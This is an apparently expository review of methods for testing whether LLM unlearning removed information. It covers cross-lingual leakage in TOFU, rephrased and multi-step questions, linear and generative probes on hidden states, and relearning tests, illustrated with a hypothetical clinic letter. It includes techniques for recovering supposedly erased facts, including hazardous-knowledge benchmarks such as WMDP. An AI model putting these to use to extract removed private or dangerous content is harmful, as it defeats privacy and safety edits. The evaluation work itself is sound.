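A correct answer isn't necessarily a leak. In TOFU, the answer to a question about where an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born is Kuwait City. A model that has never heard of him could easily guess that, but it would be unlikely to guess the florist and the game developer. The patient's diagnosis could also come from another document. So the tester has to ask a reference model the same questions in the same languages.

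Skow and colleagues build this comparison into their main measure, which they call residual access:

R = (p_edited − p_reference) / (p_original − p_reference)

Each p is the probability that a model gives the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. Suppose the original model gives the right drug a probability of 0.90, the reference model 0.05 and the edited model 0.22. Then R = 0.17/0.85 = 0.2, so a fifth of the probability the model gained from the letter remains. An R below zero suggests over-unlearning.

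### Why the translation studies disagree

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights on the English TOFU dataset, then used four methods to make it forget two of the authors in the dataset. They translated the 40 questions about these two authors into seven languages. Only 33 of 1,116 answers (2.95%) counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish, between 2.5% and 5% in French, 2.5% in Chinese, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

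Skow and colleagues got a very different result. They taught each of nine models the TOFU dataset in six languages, then had it unlearn a tenth of the dataset's authors in some or all of those languages. The table gives averages over the nine models.

| Languages used for unlearning | Answers that revealed every fact | Gibberish answers | Loss of probability on facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
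| Best set of three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the language the models learned the facts in. Xiang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on TOFU in English only. Before any unlearning, it scored 93 out of 100 on the questions in English, but only 10 to 15 in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. The model in Gupta and colleagues' study had also learned the facts in English only, so it may have answered few questions correctly in other languages even before the edit. Gupta and colleagues didn't test the unedited model on the translated questions, so the effect of the edits can't be determined from the 2.95% figure.

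Skow and colleagues' models had learned every fact in six languages. Unlearning only the English version is like using a forget set that misses most copies of a text, so one would expect a high leakage rate. Their result is the better guide for a novel with published translations, while Gupta and colleagues' setup is closer to the case of a letter that only ever existed in English.

The scoring may also explain some of the gap. Gupta and colleagues counted an answer as a leak if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3. They describe translating the questions but don't mention translating the correct answers. If they compared the outputs with English text, a correct answer in Arabic or Hindi script would score close to zero. They acknowledge they didn't check the threshold against human judgments.

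A tester who wants to know whether the English letter is still in the model should ask in German and request the answer in English. When Xiang and colleagues told their English-taught model to answer translated questions in English, its scores rose by 27 to 61 points, with the largest gain in German. The model could evidently understand the question and find the fact, but had trouble expressing it in the other language. Skow and colleagues saw the same pattern in models that learned the facts in a single language. Training raised the average probability of the correct answer by 0.82 when the question and answer were both in that language, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when both were.

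The drop from 55.3% to 13.7% probably overstates how much unlearning in all six languages removed, because gibberish also became more than five times as common. But lucky guesses alone don't explain the failure of English-only unlearning, since in eight of the nine models, 64% to 77% of the gap to the reference model remained in the other five languages.

### Related languages and different scripts

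A developer who can't unlearn the letter in every language would want to know how far unlearning it in one carries over to others. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) taught TOFU in ten languages to Aya Expanse, a multilingual model with 8 billion weights, then unlearned the facts about two of TOFU's fictional authors in one language at a time. Unlearning mostly affected that language, with some transfer between close pairs such as English and French. Three editing methods produced very similar patterns. Of the kinds of linguistic similarity they compared, similar syntax best predicted transfer.

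Xiang and colleagues found stronger transfer in models that had learned the facts in only one language. Their Turkish-taught model scored 99 in Turkish. Unlearning in English lowered this by 55 points, in German by 29, in Chinese by 17 and in Russian by 16. They conclude that a shared script and a shared language family both increase transfer. German and Turkish share a script but not a family, so the German result is consistent with the claim about script. But the large drop from English may be due more to the amount of English in the training data, and five languages are too few to separate these explanations. Unlearning in these experiments also trained the model to say it doesn't know. Refusal may spread between languages more easily than the loss of a fact, though Xiang and colleagues report similar patterns for gradient ascent and NPO.

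Unlearning in one language can affect other languages too little or too much, depending on the aim. Shao and colleagues taught a Llama model their questions in all ten languages. Unlearning a fact in one language left it partly accessible in the others when the aim was to remove it from all of them, but the effect still spread to other languages when the aim was to suppress the fact in only one.

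The script of a question matters even within one language. Skow and colleagues made a model unlearn facts using Hindi questions spelled in Latin letters, with the answers in Hindi script. For a question about one author's genre, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. When they asked the same question in Hindi script, the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. The two questions use the same words, so the edit had blocked one way of asking for the fact without removing the fact itself.

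Lizzo and Heck's *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also covers romanized Hindi and Chinese. Unlearning in English carried over better to the romanized versions than to the native scripts. It also carried over better from English to other languages than from those languages to English. Unlearning in all languages but one always improved the result in the remaining language. In a later paper, Lizzo and Heck argue that a privacy claim should name the "access paths" it was tested on. In their example, a Llama 3 model that forgot facts in English passed TOFU's forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and romanized Hindi but failed it in native-script Hindi.

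TOFU tests whether the edited model's scores differ from those of a reference model, and the edited model passes if the p-value is above 0.1. A failure doesn't prove that the facts are still accessible, because damage to the model also makes it differ from the reference. In Lizzo and Heck's comparison, gradient ascent reduced the models' usefulness to zero and failed the test by a huge margin. Skow and colleagues' Hindi example is stronger evidence that the facts remained accessible, because the correct answer was still highly probable.

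### Rewordings and indirect questions

Rewording a prompt in the same language makes less difference, at least in the available examples. After unlearning, one of Skow and colleagues' models gave the correct name a probability of 0.83 when the prompt began with "Tell me the full name of the author" and described his birth. The probability was 0.62 when the prompt was slightly reordered and asked "What is the full name".

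They sorted their rewordings into 25 types and compared many of them in pairs on the same questions. Rewordings that changed modal verbs, such as "can" or "might", left the correct answer most accessible after the edit, beating other types in 68% of comparisons. But they had won 78% of comparisons before the edit, so most of their advantage did not come from unlearning. A tester who finds a rewording that makes the correct answer more accessible in the edited model should check whether it also did so in the original.

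Shah and colleagues find that multi-step questions often bring back supposedly forgotten facts. According to *Beyond the Unlearning Mirage*, a short account on Shah's website, direct questions usually take a dominant route through the model's computations, which the edit disrupts, while multi-step questions take other routes that often remain intact. This could be a serious problem for the patient, since an edit aimed at "What illness does she have?" might leave the model able to use the diagnosis when someone asks for advice about her. A wrong answer to a multi-step question is weaker evidence than a correct one, because models often get such questions wrong even when they know each fact. The edited model's failure can count as evidence only if the unedited model answers the same question correctly.

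*Breaking Chains* (2024) proposes a remedy that splits a multi-step question into simpler ones, has the model answer them in turn, and uses a threshold to decide whether the question draws on something the model should forget. Like an output filter, the remedy suppresses the fact without changing the weights.

Jia and colleagues test with text that is further from the original. They lightly train a model on the forget set, sample text that this training made more probable, and alter the samples to make them less similar to the forget set. If the forget set is a novel, the result should be roughly like fan fiction of it. They edited three models with NPO and RMU, using a fantasy novel, toxic comments and texts on biological weapons as forget sets, and scored each edited model on the forget set and the derived text. In 61.1% of cases, the two average scores differed by more than half a standard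 deviation, and the derived text mostly looked less forgotten.

They take this as evidence that current metrics overestimate unlearning. The result does show that a good score on a passage is weak evidence that related text has been forgotten, but it doesn't show that the model's remaining ability came from the passage. A model trained without one fantasy novel could still write about wizards and dragons because it would have been trained on many others. Edits also directly lower the model's performance on the forget set, and if they lower it too far, other text will look less forgotten by comparison. Jia and colleagues left out measures that need a retrained model because of the cost, but comparison with such a model is the only way to find out how well the derived text should score.

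Gupta and colleagues recovered far more with adversarial English prompts than with translated questions, though they scored the two kinds of answer differently.

### From short facts to whole passages

Nearly all of these results concern short facts, mostly about TOFU's invented authors, which the models learned as questions and answers shortly before the edit. The results may not apply to a letter that appeared among billions of web pages in the training data. The model learned the letter as running text and may recite it without being able to answer questions about it.

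The closest evidence on whole passages comes from Skow and colleagues, who used 100 news documents with human translations in eight languages. They compared ways of choosing which languages to unlearn a document in, and measured how probable the text remained in the others. When the prompt was the beginning of a document, their selection method reduced residual access by 4.6 points (6.1%) for an Aya model and 2.3 points (2.6%) for a Qwen model. These figures imply that an average choice of languages left about 75% of the gap to the reference model for Aya and 89% for Qwen. The reductions were even smaller for prompts from the middle of a document. So unlearning a document in some languages seems to do little to its translations, at least in models that have learned those translations.

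None of these studies tests whether a model that memorized a letter only in English can write it out in German. A tester could give the edited model a translated prefix, but exact matching doesn't work because the suffix has many correct translations. It would make more sense to sample several continuations and check each for the diagnosis and the drug. The tester could then repeat this with a reference model and with the original model, which may not be able to produce the content in German either.

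## Reading the passage from hidden states

The tests so far use only the model's output, either text or probabilities. A tester who has the weights can also examine the hidden states that the model computes before producing that output. An edit might change only a later layer, so that the early layers still compute "lamotrigine" from the opening of the clinic letter but the later layer removes it. The model could then pass every test of its output while its hidden states still contain the name of the drug.

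Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and each produces a hidden state of 4,096 numbers per token. People can't read a drug's name directly from these numbers, so researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier or decoder that takes hidden states as input.

### Linear probes and single passages

A *linear probe* gives each number in the hidden state h a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

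p(label is 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training finds the weights w and the constant b that best separate two kinds of example. *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection* (2024) used such a probe to guess whether a text was in a model's training data.

In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test with two controls, a classifier that saw only the words and surface statistics of each text and a probe trained on shuffled labels. On Qwen2-7B, the real probe reached an AUC of 0.78, well above the text-only classifier, but the seen and unseen texts came from different periods. On Tulu 3, where they compared texts used in the final training stages with texts held out of those stages, the best AUCs were only 0.55 and 0.61.

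These probes learn from many texts, but a linear probe trained on a single passage can't show whether the model retains it. Suppose the tester puts the clinic letter after various neutral openings, does the same with a copy that names a different drug, and trains a probe to tell the two apart. The probe will always succeed, because hidden states depend on the tokens the model has just read. The vector for "lamotrigine" differs from the vector for "salbutamol" in any model, including one that wasn't trained on the letter. *Bird's Eye* (2021) describes the general form of this problem as a debate over whether a trained classifier probes the model or just solves the task itself.

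An experiment by Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, shows how misleading this can be. They trained a tiny model of about 810,000 weights until it recited "The launch code for Project Orion is 88492". They then looked for the responsible *attention head*, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. They changed the project's name in the prompt, which stopped the model from producing the code, then restored the original output of one head at a time. Restoring a single head out of 32 brought the code back completely.

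Editing only that head, which holds 0.76% of the weights, cut the probability of the code from 1.0000 to 0.0001 and barely affected the model's predictions of other text. A linear probe on the head's output had an accuracy of 1.000 both before and after the edit. Rupa and Andy conclude that the edit suppressed the code without erasing it.

The probe can't support that conclusion. In a repeat with eight secrets, the edit failed to suppress four of them, and the probe scored 1.000 on all eight. Rupa and Andy argue that the probe isn't just reading tokens, because it also separates the sentence from a decoy with the same prefix and the code 12345. But the digits still differ, and a token-reading probe needs only one different token to separate the two. They also show that accuracy falls to 0.5 when they set the model's input vectors to zero. A token-reading probe would fail the same way, because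 the zeroed vectors contain no information about the tokens. They call the single-secret probe "saturated by construction", and their main experiment uses a different design.

### Why erasing a concept doesn't erase a sentence

*LEACE* (2023) shows how to change hidden states so that no linear probe can find a given *concept* in them. A concept here is a label that every example has, such as whether a text is about a man or a woman.

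Its central result is that no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if the mean hidden state is the same for every label. This holds for any loss that is convex in the classifier's scores, including the one usually used to train classifiers. A linear classifier's average score over the examples with a given label depends only on their mean. With a convex loss, replacing each example with the mean for its label never raises the average loss. If the means are equal, this replacement makes all the examples identical, so no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess.

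To make the means coincide, the method transforms each hidden state x:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

Here E[X] is the overall mean, W rescales the hidden states so they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions correlated with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. This transformation changes the hidden states least on average among all linear transformations, with a constant shift allowed, that make the means equal.

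The clinic letter's suffix is a chain of 50 predictions, not a label. The model makes each prediction from a different hidden state, choosing among tens of thousands of tokens. A developer could define a two-valued label, "this is the letter" or "this is some other text", and erase it, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this removes at most one direction from the hidden state. The model could still use the rest of the hidden state to predict each next token.

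Using the next token as the label would remove far too much. Llama 2 7B has 32,000 possible tokens, so up to 31,999 directions could correlate with the label, but its hidden states have only 4,096 dimensions. Erasing all the correlated directions could turn every hidden state into the same vector, which would leave the model unable to predict anything.

Even for an ordinary concept, the guarantee doesn't extend to the model's output. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives an example in which each hidden state is two numbers, and the states form one cluster in each quadrant of a plane. Suppose the top-right and bottom-left clusters come from texts about patients with epilepsy, and the other two from texts about other patients. Both groups have the same mean, so the label is linearly erased. But a classifier that chooses among four classes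 can identify the quadrant, which reveals the label. A language model's last step is a classifier of this kind with tens of thousands of classes.

The guarantee also applies to the whole population of texts used to calculate the means, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that it doesn't hold within subgroups. A linear probe might fail to find a diagnosis across all medical letters but still find it among letters from one clinic.

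### Testing the probe on a text it never saw

Rupa and Andy's main design avoids the problem of token reading by testing the probe on a text that it wasn't trained on:

1. Collect memorized texts, such as the openings of common software licences. For Pythia-70M, a text qualifies if its average log-probability per token is above −2.
2. For each one, make a control with the same prefix and a resampled continuation of the same length.
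3. Put each text and control after 24 neutral openings, such as "Here is a passage:", and record the hidden state of the last token at every layer.
4. Leave out one memorized text. Train a linear probe to separate the other memorized texts from their controls, and test it on the one left out. Repeat for each text.
5. Do the same with shuffled labels, which should give an accuracy of about 0.5.
6. Do the same with a second set of texts that the model has not memorized, to find out how well a probe can separate any text from this kind of control.

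The result for each layer is

gap = accuracy on memorized texts − accuracy on texts that are not memorized

A probe trained on the Apache licence can't recognize the MIT licence by its tokens. If it still classifies the MIT licence as memorized, the hidden states of memorized texts must have something in common. The table gives averages over layers.

| Model | Memorized texts | Accuracy, memorized | Accuracy, not memorized | Gap |
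|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 7 | 0.772 | 0.449 | +0.323 |
| GPT-2 medium | 7 | 0.749 | 0.558 | +0.191 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 0.907 | 0.608 | +0.299 |

The test can show a gap even when a model has memorized nothing. Rupa and Andy ran it on a network with the same architecture as Pythia-70M but random weights, and the average gap was +0.19, more than half that of the trained model. This part of the gap must therefore come from differences between the two sets of texts.

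The comparison is more favourable at the last layer, where the gap was −0.04 for the random network and, in a later run, +0.37 for the trained model. Training evidently makes the memorized texts similar there. It is less certain that memorization is the reason, since most of the texts are licences and other boilerplate. Rupa and Andy checked this on GPT-2 medium with 19 passages of legal prose that the model had not memorized. At the layer with the largest gap, the probe labelled only 14.9% of them as memorized, which is good evidence that style alone doesn't explain the result, at least for that model. There is no random-weight control for GPT-2 medium or Mistral 7B.

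The standard for "memorized" is also loose. An average log-probability of −2 is a probability of 0.135 per token, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for 50 tokens, far below what Llama assigned to books it was not trained on. The pool's average was higher, at −0.73, so the loose standard affects the weakest texts more than the overall result.

The probe's failures matter more to someone checking the clinic letter. On GPT-2 medium, it was almost perfect on licences and web boilerplate but no better than chance on code, with an accuracy of 0.50. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M on the sentence about Project Orion until it gave each token a probability of about 0.99. The model could then recite the sentence almost without fail, but a probe trained on naturally memorized texts scored 0.50 on it at nearly every layer. A planted sentence would therefore be a poor way to calibrate this probe, and a chance-level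 score on the letter would be very little evidence of whether the model still holds it.

### Seven texts are very few

With only seven memorized texts, it's hard to tell a real signal from luck. The 24 openings add hidden states but no new texts, and the probe tends to get all 24 copies of the Apache licence right or all of them wrong. In one of Rupa and Andy's experiments on GPT-2 medium, the probe had 84 examples with 1,024 numbers each. With that many numbers, a linear classifier can almost always separate 84 examples perfectly, however they are labelled, so only its accuracy on the text left out of training is informative.

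To estimate how high accuracy could get by chance on Pythia-70M, Rupa and Andy repeatedly shuffled the labels and recorded the highest accuracy across depths 2 to 6 each time. The 95th percentile was 0.929, or 13/14, which is one mistake among seven texts and seven controls. Several of their accuracies with the real labels are no higher than this, including the 0.929 for the unedited model.

They also report that five random seeds gave practically the same gap, which shows only that fitting the same probe to the same data gives the same answer. Dropping one text at a time is more informative. Without the BSD licence, the average gap on GPT-2 medium fell from +0.191 to +0.095. The average stayed positive whichever text they dropped, but a different set of seven texts might have given quite a different result. For Pythia-70M they used a better basis, a pool of 30 texts that they verified were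 in the training data.

Brain imaging studies have the same difficulty, with few patients and many measurements of each. In *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, a fixed classifier with 61% accuracy on 268 people scored from 35% to 95% on test sets of 20. According to *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, classifiers can reach 70% accuracy on small datasets even when the labels carry no information.

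### A probe that is always wrong

Rupa and Andy also propose an edit called *probe-geometry alignment*. At each layer, it trains the model to give memorized texts and their controls the same score along the probe's direction. They first presented the results as erasure "below chance" because the probe's accuracy fell well under 0.5.

But a probe that is wrong every time separates the two groups perfectly. Anyone who knows that it is always wrong can reverse its answers and be right every time. A revised version of the paper therefore reports max(accuracy, 1 − accuracy) as well:

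| Model | Accuracy after the edit | With the sign corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny test model | 0.189 | 0.811 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.107 | 0.893 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.061 | 0.939 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.417 | 0.583 |

The first column suggests that erasure was nearly total in three of the four models, but the second suggests that the groups are still easy to tell apart.

The correction can also mislead, because leaving a text out can by itself make a probe consistently wrong. Suppose each hidden state is a single number. Two memorized texts have the values 1 and −1, and their controls have −1 and 1. Both groups contain the same two values, so the number carries no general information about memorization. If the tester leaves out the first text and its control, the probe is trained on a memorized text with the value −1 and a control with the value 1. It learns that memorized texts have low values and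 gets both omitted items wrong. If the tester leaves out the second pair instead, the probe learns the opposite rule and again gets both wrong, so the accuracy is 0 and the corrected accuracy is 1.

The same thing can happen whenever an edit makes the two groups' means equal, which is the condition for linear erasure in *LEACE*. Leaving out one text then shifts the mean of the rest away from it. The 0.939 for GPT-2 medium could therefore mean that the signal survived with its sign reversed, or that the edit worked on these seven texts. Testing the probe on memorized texts that were not used in the edit or in training the probe would distinguish the two, because a reversed signal would carry over to them. The 0.583 for Mistral 7B needs no special explanation, since the corrected accuracy can never be below 0.5 and there were only five texts.

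### Recall can change without the probe's reading, and the reverse

Rupa and Andy tested whether Pythia-70M needs the probe's direction in order to recite. At layer 4, they removed that direction from every hidden state,

h′ = h − (h · w)w

where w is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. The gap at that layer fell from +0.44 to −0.19. By layer 6 it was back at +0.42, slightly above its original value, so the later layers must have rebuilt the signal from other directions.

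The model kept most of its recall. The log-probability of the seven texts fell by an average of 0.105 per token, which makes a 50-token text about 190 times less probable. By comparison, when Rupa and Andy edited GPT-2 medium to stop it reciting the Apache licence, the log-probability fell by 11.6 per token. Pushing the hidden states of Pythia-70M a short way against the probe's direction reduced recall about as much as pushing them in a random direction. The direction that best reveals memorized text to a linear probe apparently has no special role in reciting it.

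The tiny model gave the opposite result, losing recall while the probe remained accurate. This version had 18 prefixes, nine of which it had memorized with a fixed continuation. After an edit restricted to three attention heads, the model gave a memorized continuation a probability of about 0.00003, but the leave-one-out probe's maximum accuracy was still between 0.83 and 0.89. This is much better evidence than the earlier score of 1.000 because the probe was tested on a prefix it had not been trained on.

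For comparison, Rupa and Andy trained a reference model, the teacher, on all 18 prefixes with a new random continuation each time, so it never had a fixed string to memorize. They then trained the original model to imitate the teacher's output probabilities, a procedure called *distillation*. The resulting student, like the teacher, gave very low probabilities to the continuations the original model had memorized. The table shows the probe's accuracy at each depth.

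| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.656 | 0.739 | 0.883 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Student | 0.656 | 0.733 | 0.867 | 0.922 | 0.917 |
| Teacher | 0.661 | 0.656 | 0.633 | 0.589 | 0.533 |

The student's highest reading is 0.922, and the teacher's is 0.661. Without the teacher's reading for comparison, we couldn't tell how much of the 0.922 comes from memory. At depth 3, about 81% of the difference between the original and the teacher remains.

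The experiment used only one teacher and a very small model. The probe is also limited to identifying prefixes that once had a memorized continuation, and doesn't reveal the continuation itself. For the clinic letter, that would be like learning that the letter was in the training data without learning the diagnosis from the model.

### A probe that generates text

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh and colleagues try to recover the content itself. They begin with a theorem about how hidden states can contain information that doesn't appear in the output.

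A model's last step multiplies the hidden state R by a matrix M, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. So if moving R along some direction v raises all the scores almost equally, the move is almost invisible in the output. Let ε be the largest amount by which any token's score departs from the common shift, with that shift chosen to make ε as small as possible. Suppose that the position of R along v is μ_S, which depends on the sensitive content S, plus random noise with variance τ². Then, according to the theorem,

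I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² × Var(μ_S)

I is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Z is the token the model outputs, C is the text it has read so far, and N(μ_S) measures how widely μ_S spreads. The first line doesn't involve the last step, and the second goes to zero as ε does. So a developer could stop the last step from using information about the patient's drug and still leave that information in the hidden state.

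The idea is sound, but the second line doesn't measure suppression. In a language model, the text so far determines the hidden state and therefore the output probabilities. Once C is known, S can't add anything about Z, so I(S; Z | C) is zero even for a model that recites the letter perfectly. The theorem also assumes noise independent of the text, but a hidden state computed from that text has no such noise. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, avoid these difficulties by proving a simpler statement, that a model can give the same outputs as a retrained one on every example and still have different hidden states. Neither theorem shows that actual edits leave information behind.

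For that, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a *generative probe* on each layer of each edited model. It starts as a copy of the model's own last step. They train it to predict the answers in the forget set from that layer's hidden states, minimizing

−Σ log P(a_t | R(q, a_1 … a_{t−1}))

where q is the question and the a's are the tokens of the answer. They train on 80% of the forget set and test on the other 20%, where the probe has to write its answers freely.

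On TOFU, the probes on the hidden states of almost all the edited models recovered more correct answers than the models gave in their output. On the news half of MUSE, the edited models' continuations had almost no overlap with the articles, but text from probes on several layers had significant overlap. On questions about the articles, probes on the final layers scored higher than every edited model's output.

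One MUSE question is what year the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. The models edited with NPO, SimNPO and a more robust variant of NPO answered 2004, 2000 and 2001, but probes on layer 28 of all three gave the correct year.

On WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, the ranking of unlearning methods depended on the probe. RMU, which scrambles hidden states, appears to work well when a linear probe has to choose among four answers, but Reisizadeh and colleagues found it substantially more vulnerable than NPO and SimNPO when the probe generates text.

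### Could the probe have supplied the answers?

For Llama 2 7B, the matrix in such a probe has about 131 million weights (32,000 tokens times 4,096 numbers), so the probe can learn a great deal from its own training data. On MUSE, 80 questions or 80 articles are enough to train it.

The risk is greatest on TOFU. The forget set has 400 questions, 20 for each of 20 authors. The paper describes splitting the questions, not the authors, into training and test parts. If the split was random, about 16 of an author's questions would be in the training part and four in the test part. Because each question includes the author's name, the hidden states contain it too. The probe could learn from the 16 training answers that this name goes with Kuwait City and a florist father, and use that on the other four. It would then succeed even on a model that was never trained on facts about the author. Putting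 all of an author's questions on the same side of the split would prevent this.

A probe trained on 80 other news articles can't learn the wording of an article it never saw, but it can learn the BBC's style. The retrained model in the earlier MUSE comparison scored about 21 when continuing articles it had never seen, while the NPO model in this study scored 0.3. The probe might raise the NPO model's score to 21 just by restoring ordinary news prose, so only a score clearly above 21 would be evidence that the model remembers the article.

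The stag party example has a similar problem. Elton John and David Furnish's civil partnership in December 2005 received heavy press coverage, so a model trained without the BBC article could easily know the year, and a probe trained to give short factual answers might extract it.

Training the same probe in the same way on a retrained model's hidden states and comparing the scores would settle most of this. Reisizadeh and colleagues name no retrained model among those they probed, although MUSE supplies one and TOFU makes it easy to produce one. Their results show that a trained probe recovers more from the hidden states than appears in the edited model's output, but how much of this comes from the forgotten text is unknown.

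Studies with better controls suggest that the correction could be large. Yong and colleagues trained ten reference image classifiers without the class to be forgotten. In one edited classifier, a linear probe still identified the forgotten class 46.0% of the time, which was close to the figure for retraining. A network that never saw a class can still represent its images in a way that distinguishes them from others.

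Yong and colleagues also compared other classifiers with the reference models, scoring how similarly two networks represent the same images on a scale from 0 to 1. On the forgotten images, a newly retrained classifier scored 0.80, while one edited with Scrub scored only 0.52, although neither predicted the forgotten class. The lower score shows that the edit didn't reproduce retraining, but not that the classifier retained information about the class. Another method, for example, scored 0.02 because it had wrecked the network.

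Dai and colleagues offer a control for language models that doesn't need retraining from scratch. They compare a linear probe that predicts the next token with two other predictors:

D = loss when guessing without the hidden state − loss of the probe

U = loss when guessing without the hidden state − loss of the model's own last step, applied to the same layer

D measures how much a probe can decode from a hidden state, and U measures how much the model's own last step could decode from it. Before the model was trained on any of the test problems, D was already positive in the early layers and rose from there. A positive D alone is therefore not evidence that a model was trained on a text, since we would expect one from hidden states used to predict text.

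They therefore look at how D and U change when the model trains on some problems and not on others:

effect = average change for problems in the training data − average change for the others

After ordinary fine-tuning, the effect on both D and U grew with the number of passes through the data. With two methods that use reinforcement learning to make a model reveal its training data, the effect on U at the last layer reached +0.18 and +0.20 (in natural-log units per token) on two sets of mathematics problems, with no comparable effect on D. How a model uses its hidden states can evidently change a good deal while the information in them stays about the same.

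The same subtraction would work for an edit. If D falls by 0.5 for both the clinic letter and similar letters that the model never saw, the edit has only made this kind of letter harder to decode. Like any before-and-after comparison, the subtraction can't show whether the final D for the clinic letter matches its value in a model that never saw the letter.

### From a decoded word to what the model stores

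Suppose a probe recovers "lamotrigine" from the hidden state at the end of the letter's prefix. That state depends only on the prompt and the model's weights. If the prompt doesn't contain or suggest the drug, and the probe's training data included nothing about this patient, the information must come from the weights. If the same procedure also fails on several reference models, the information must have entered the weights through the letter. The removal would then have failed, even if the edited model never writes the word.

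Recovering the drug from hidden states would not show which weights hold the information, since every layer's hidden state depends on all the layers before it, or that the model still uses the information. To recover the whole letter, the probe would have to produce the other tokens too. Some of them will be easy to guess if the tester supplies the true text before each one, as Reisizadeh and colleagues do in training their probe.

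A trained probe can supply the answer itself, and the simplest way to avoid this is to use U, which needs no training because it applies the model's last step to an earlier layer. A tester could use it to rank "lamotrigine" against other drugs at each layer, and do the same for letters that the model never saw. A high rank at layer 20 that drops sharply by layer 32 would be hard to explain if the drug's name were gone. This method is less sensitive than a trained probe, especially in early layers, where Dai and colleagues found that the model's last step did worse than guessing without the hidden state.

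A failure to decode the drug is weaker evidence, whichever method the tester uses. The information may be spread over several tokens' hidden states, or be in a form that a linear decoder can't extract. It may also be absent for this prompt and appear for another, because the model computes new hidden states for every input, and a fact stored in the weights may not appear in them until the input makes it relevant.

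## Retraining the edited model briefly

The weights may hold part of the clinic letter even if no prompt brings it up in the model's output or hidden states. Another test is to train the edited model a little more and see whether the letter comes back, which researchers call *relearning*. If the edit only blocked the letter, a small change to the weights may unblock it, while a model that holds nothing of the letter has to learn it like any other new text.

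### Counting the steps

The test compares two speeds:

relearn-time ratio = steps until the edited model reaches a fixed level of recall / steps until a reference model reaches the same level

A step is one update of the weights. The edited and reference models train on the same text with the same settings. The target level of recall could be an average probability of 0.9 for the suffix's tokens. Suppose the edited model reaches it in 8 steps, and five reference models take between 38 and 44, with a median of 40. The ratio of 8 to the median is 0.2. The gap between the edited model and the reference models is far larger than the differences among the reference models, and it most likely comes from the letter.

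Research on image classifiers used this ratio earlier, under the name *anamnesis index*. In that work, the reference is a classifier retrained from scratch without the forgotten images, and the level of recall is an accuracy within a set margin of the original model's. The target is 1. A value well below 1 means that some information about the forgotten images remains, and a value well above 1 suggests that the edit went too far.

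Measurements of relearning time often lack a baseline. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, call the lack of a reliable baseline the main problem with relearning time. The number of training steps needed to recover a fact can't, on its own, show whether the edit hid the fact or removed it.

A tester without a reference model can use matched controls. They make fresh copies of the edited model, train each copy on one clinic letter that the model never saw, and count the steps it takes to learn the letter. The removed letter's rank among the controls gives a p-value, as in the conformal test. The controls also correct for general damage, because an edit that makes the model slow to learn anything will slow its learning of every letter. Each run takes a few dozen updates on about 100 tokens, so a hundred runs need far less computation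 than training a reference model from scratch.

The learning rate has to be low enough for the step count to be informative. If the model learns every control in three steps, it can't learn the clinic letter much faster.

### Training on the passage itself

The most direct test is to retrain the edited model on the text the developer tried to remove. Rupa and Andy did this with the tiny model they had taught a launch code and then edited to suppress the code. They tried edits to different parts of the network and counted the training steps until the probability of the code was above 0.9 again. It took one step after the edit they used elsewhere in the paper, two after an edit to the vectors that represent the input tokens, and three after edits that included the feed-forward layers. They conclude that if a secret returns in one step, the edit never removed it.

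Rupa and Andy didn't run the same test on a model that had never seen the code, so we don't know how fast such a model would learn it. It might learn quickly, because the code has only five digits, and a model that already expects five digits there lacks 17 bits of information. The result for the unedited model is also odd. That model already gave the code a probability of 1.000, but they report that it needed two steps to pass 0.9. If a model that can already produce the code takes two steps to "recover" it, the differences between one, two and three steps probably mean very little.

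In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) included a model that had never seen the material being relearned. Their study is about ordinary fine-tuning on a narrower range of text rather than unlearning, but it raises the same question of whether a model has lost an ability or just stopped showing it. They trained a model with 34 million weights on documents that switch at random between English and French, then continued training it on English only. The model almost stopped producing French in fewer than 100 steps. At four points between 100 and 100,000 steps, they resumed training on the bilingual text and measured how fast the model's predictions of French improved. For comparison, they gave the same bilingual training to a model trained only on English and to one that started from random weights.

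After 100 steps of English, the model recovered its French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, it took nearly as long to relearn it as the model trained only on English took to learn it. The English-only model was itself faster than the one with random weights, because part of what it had learned about English was useful for French. Random weights are therefore a poor reference, since even a model never trained on French would seem to retain some by comparison.

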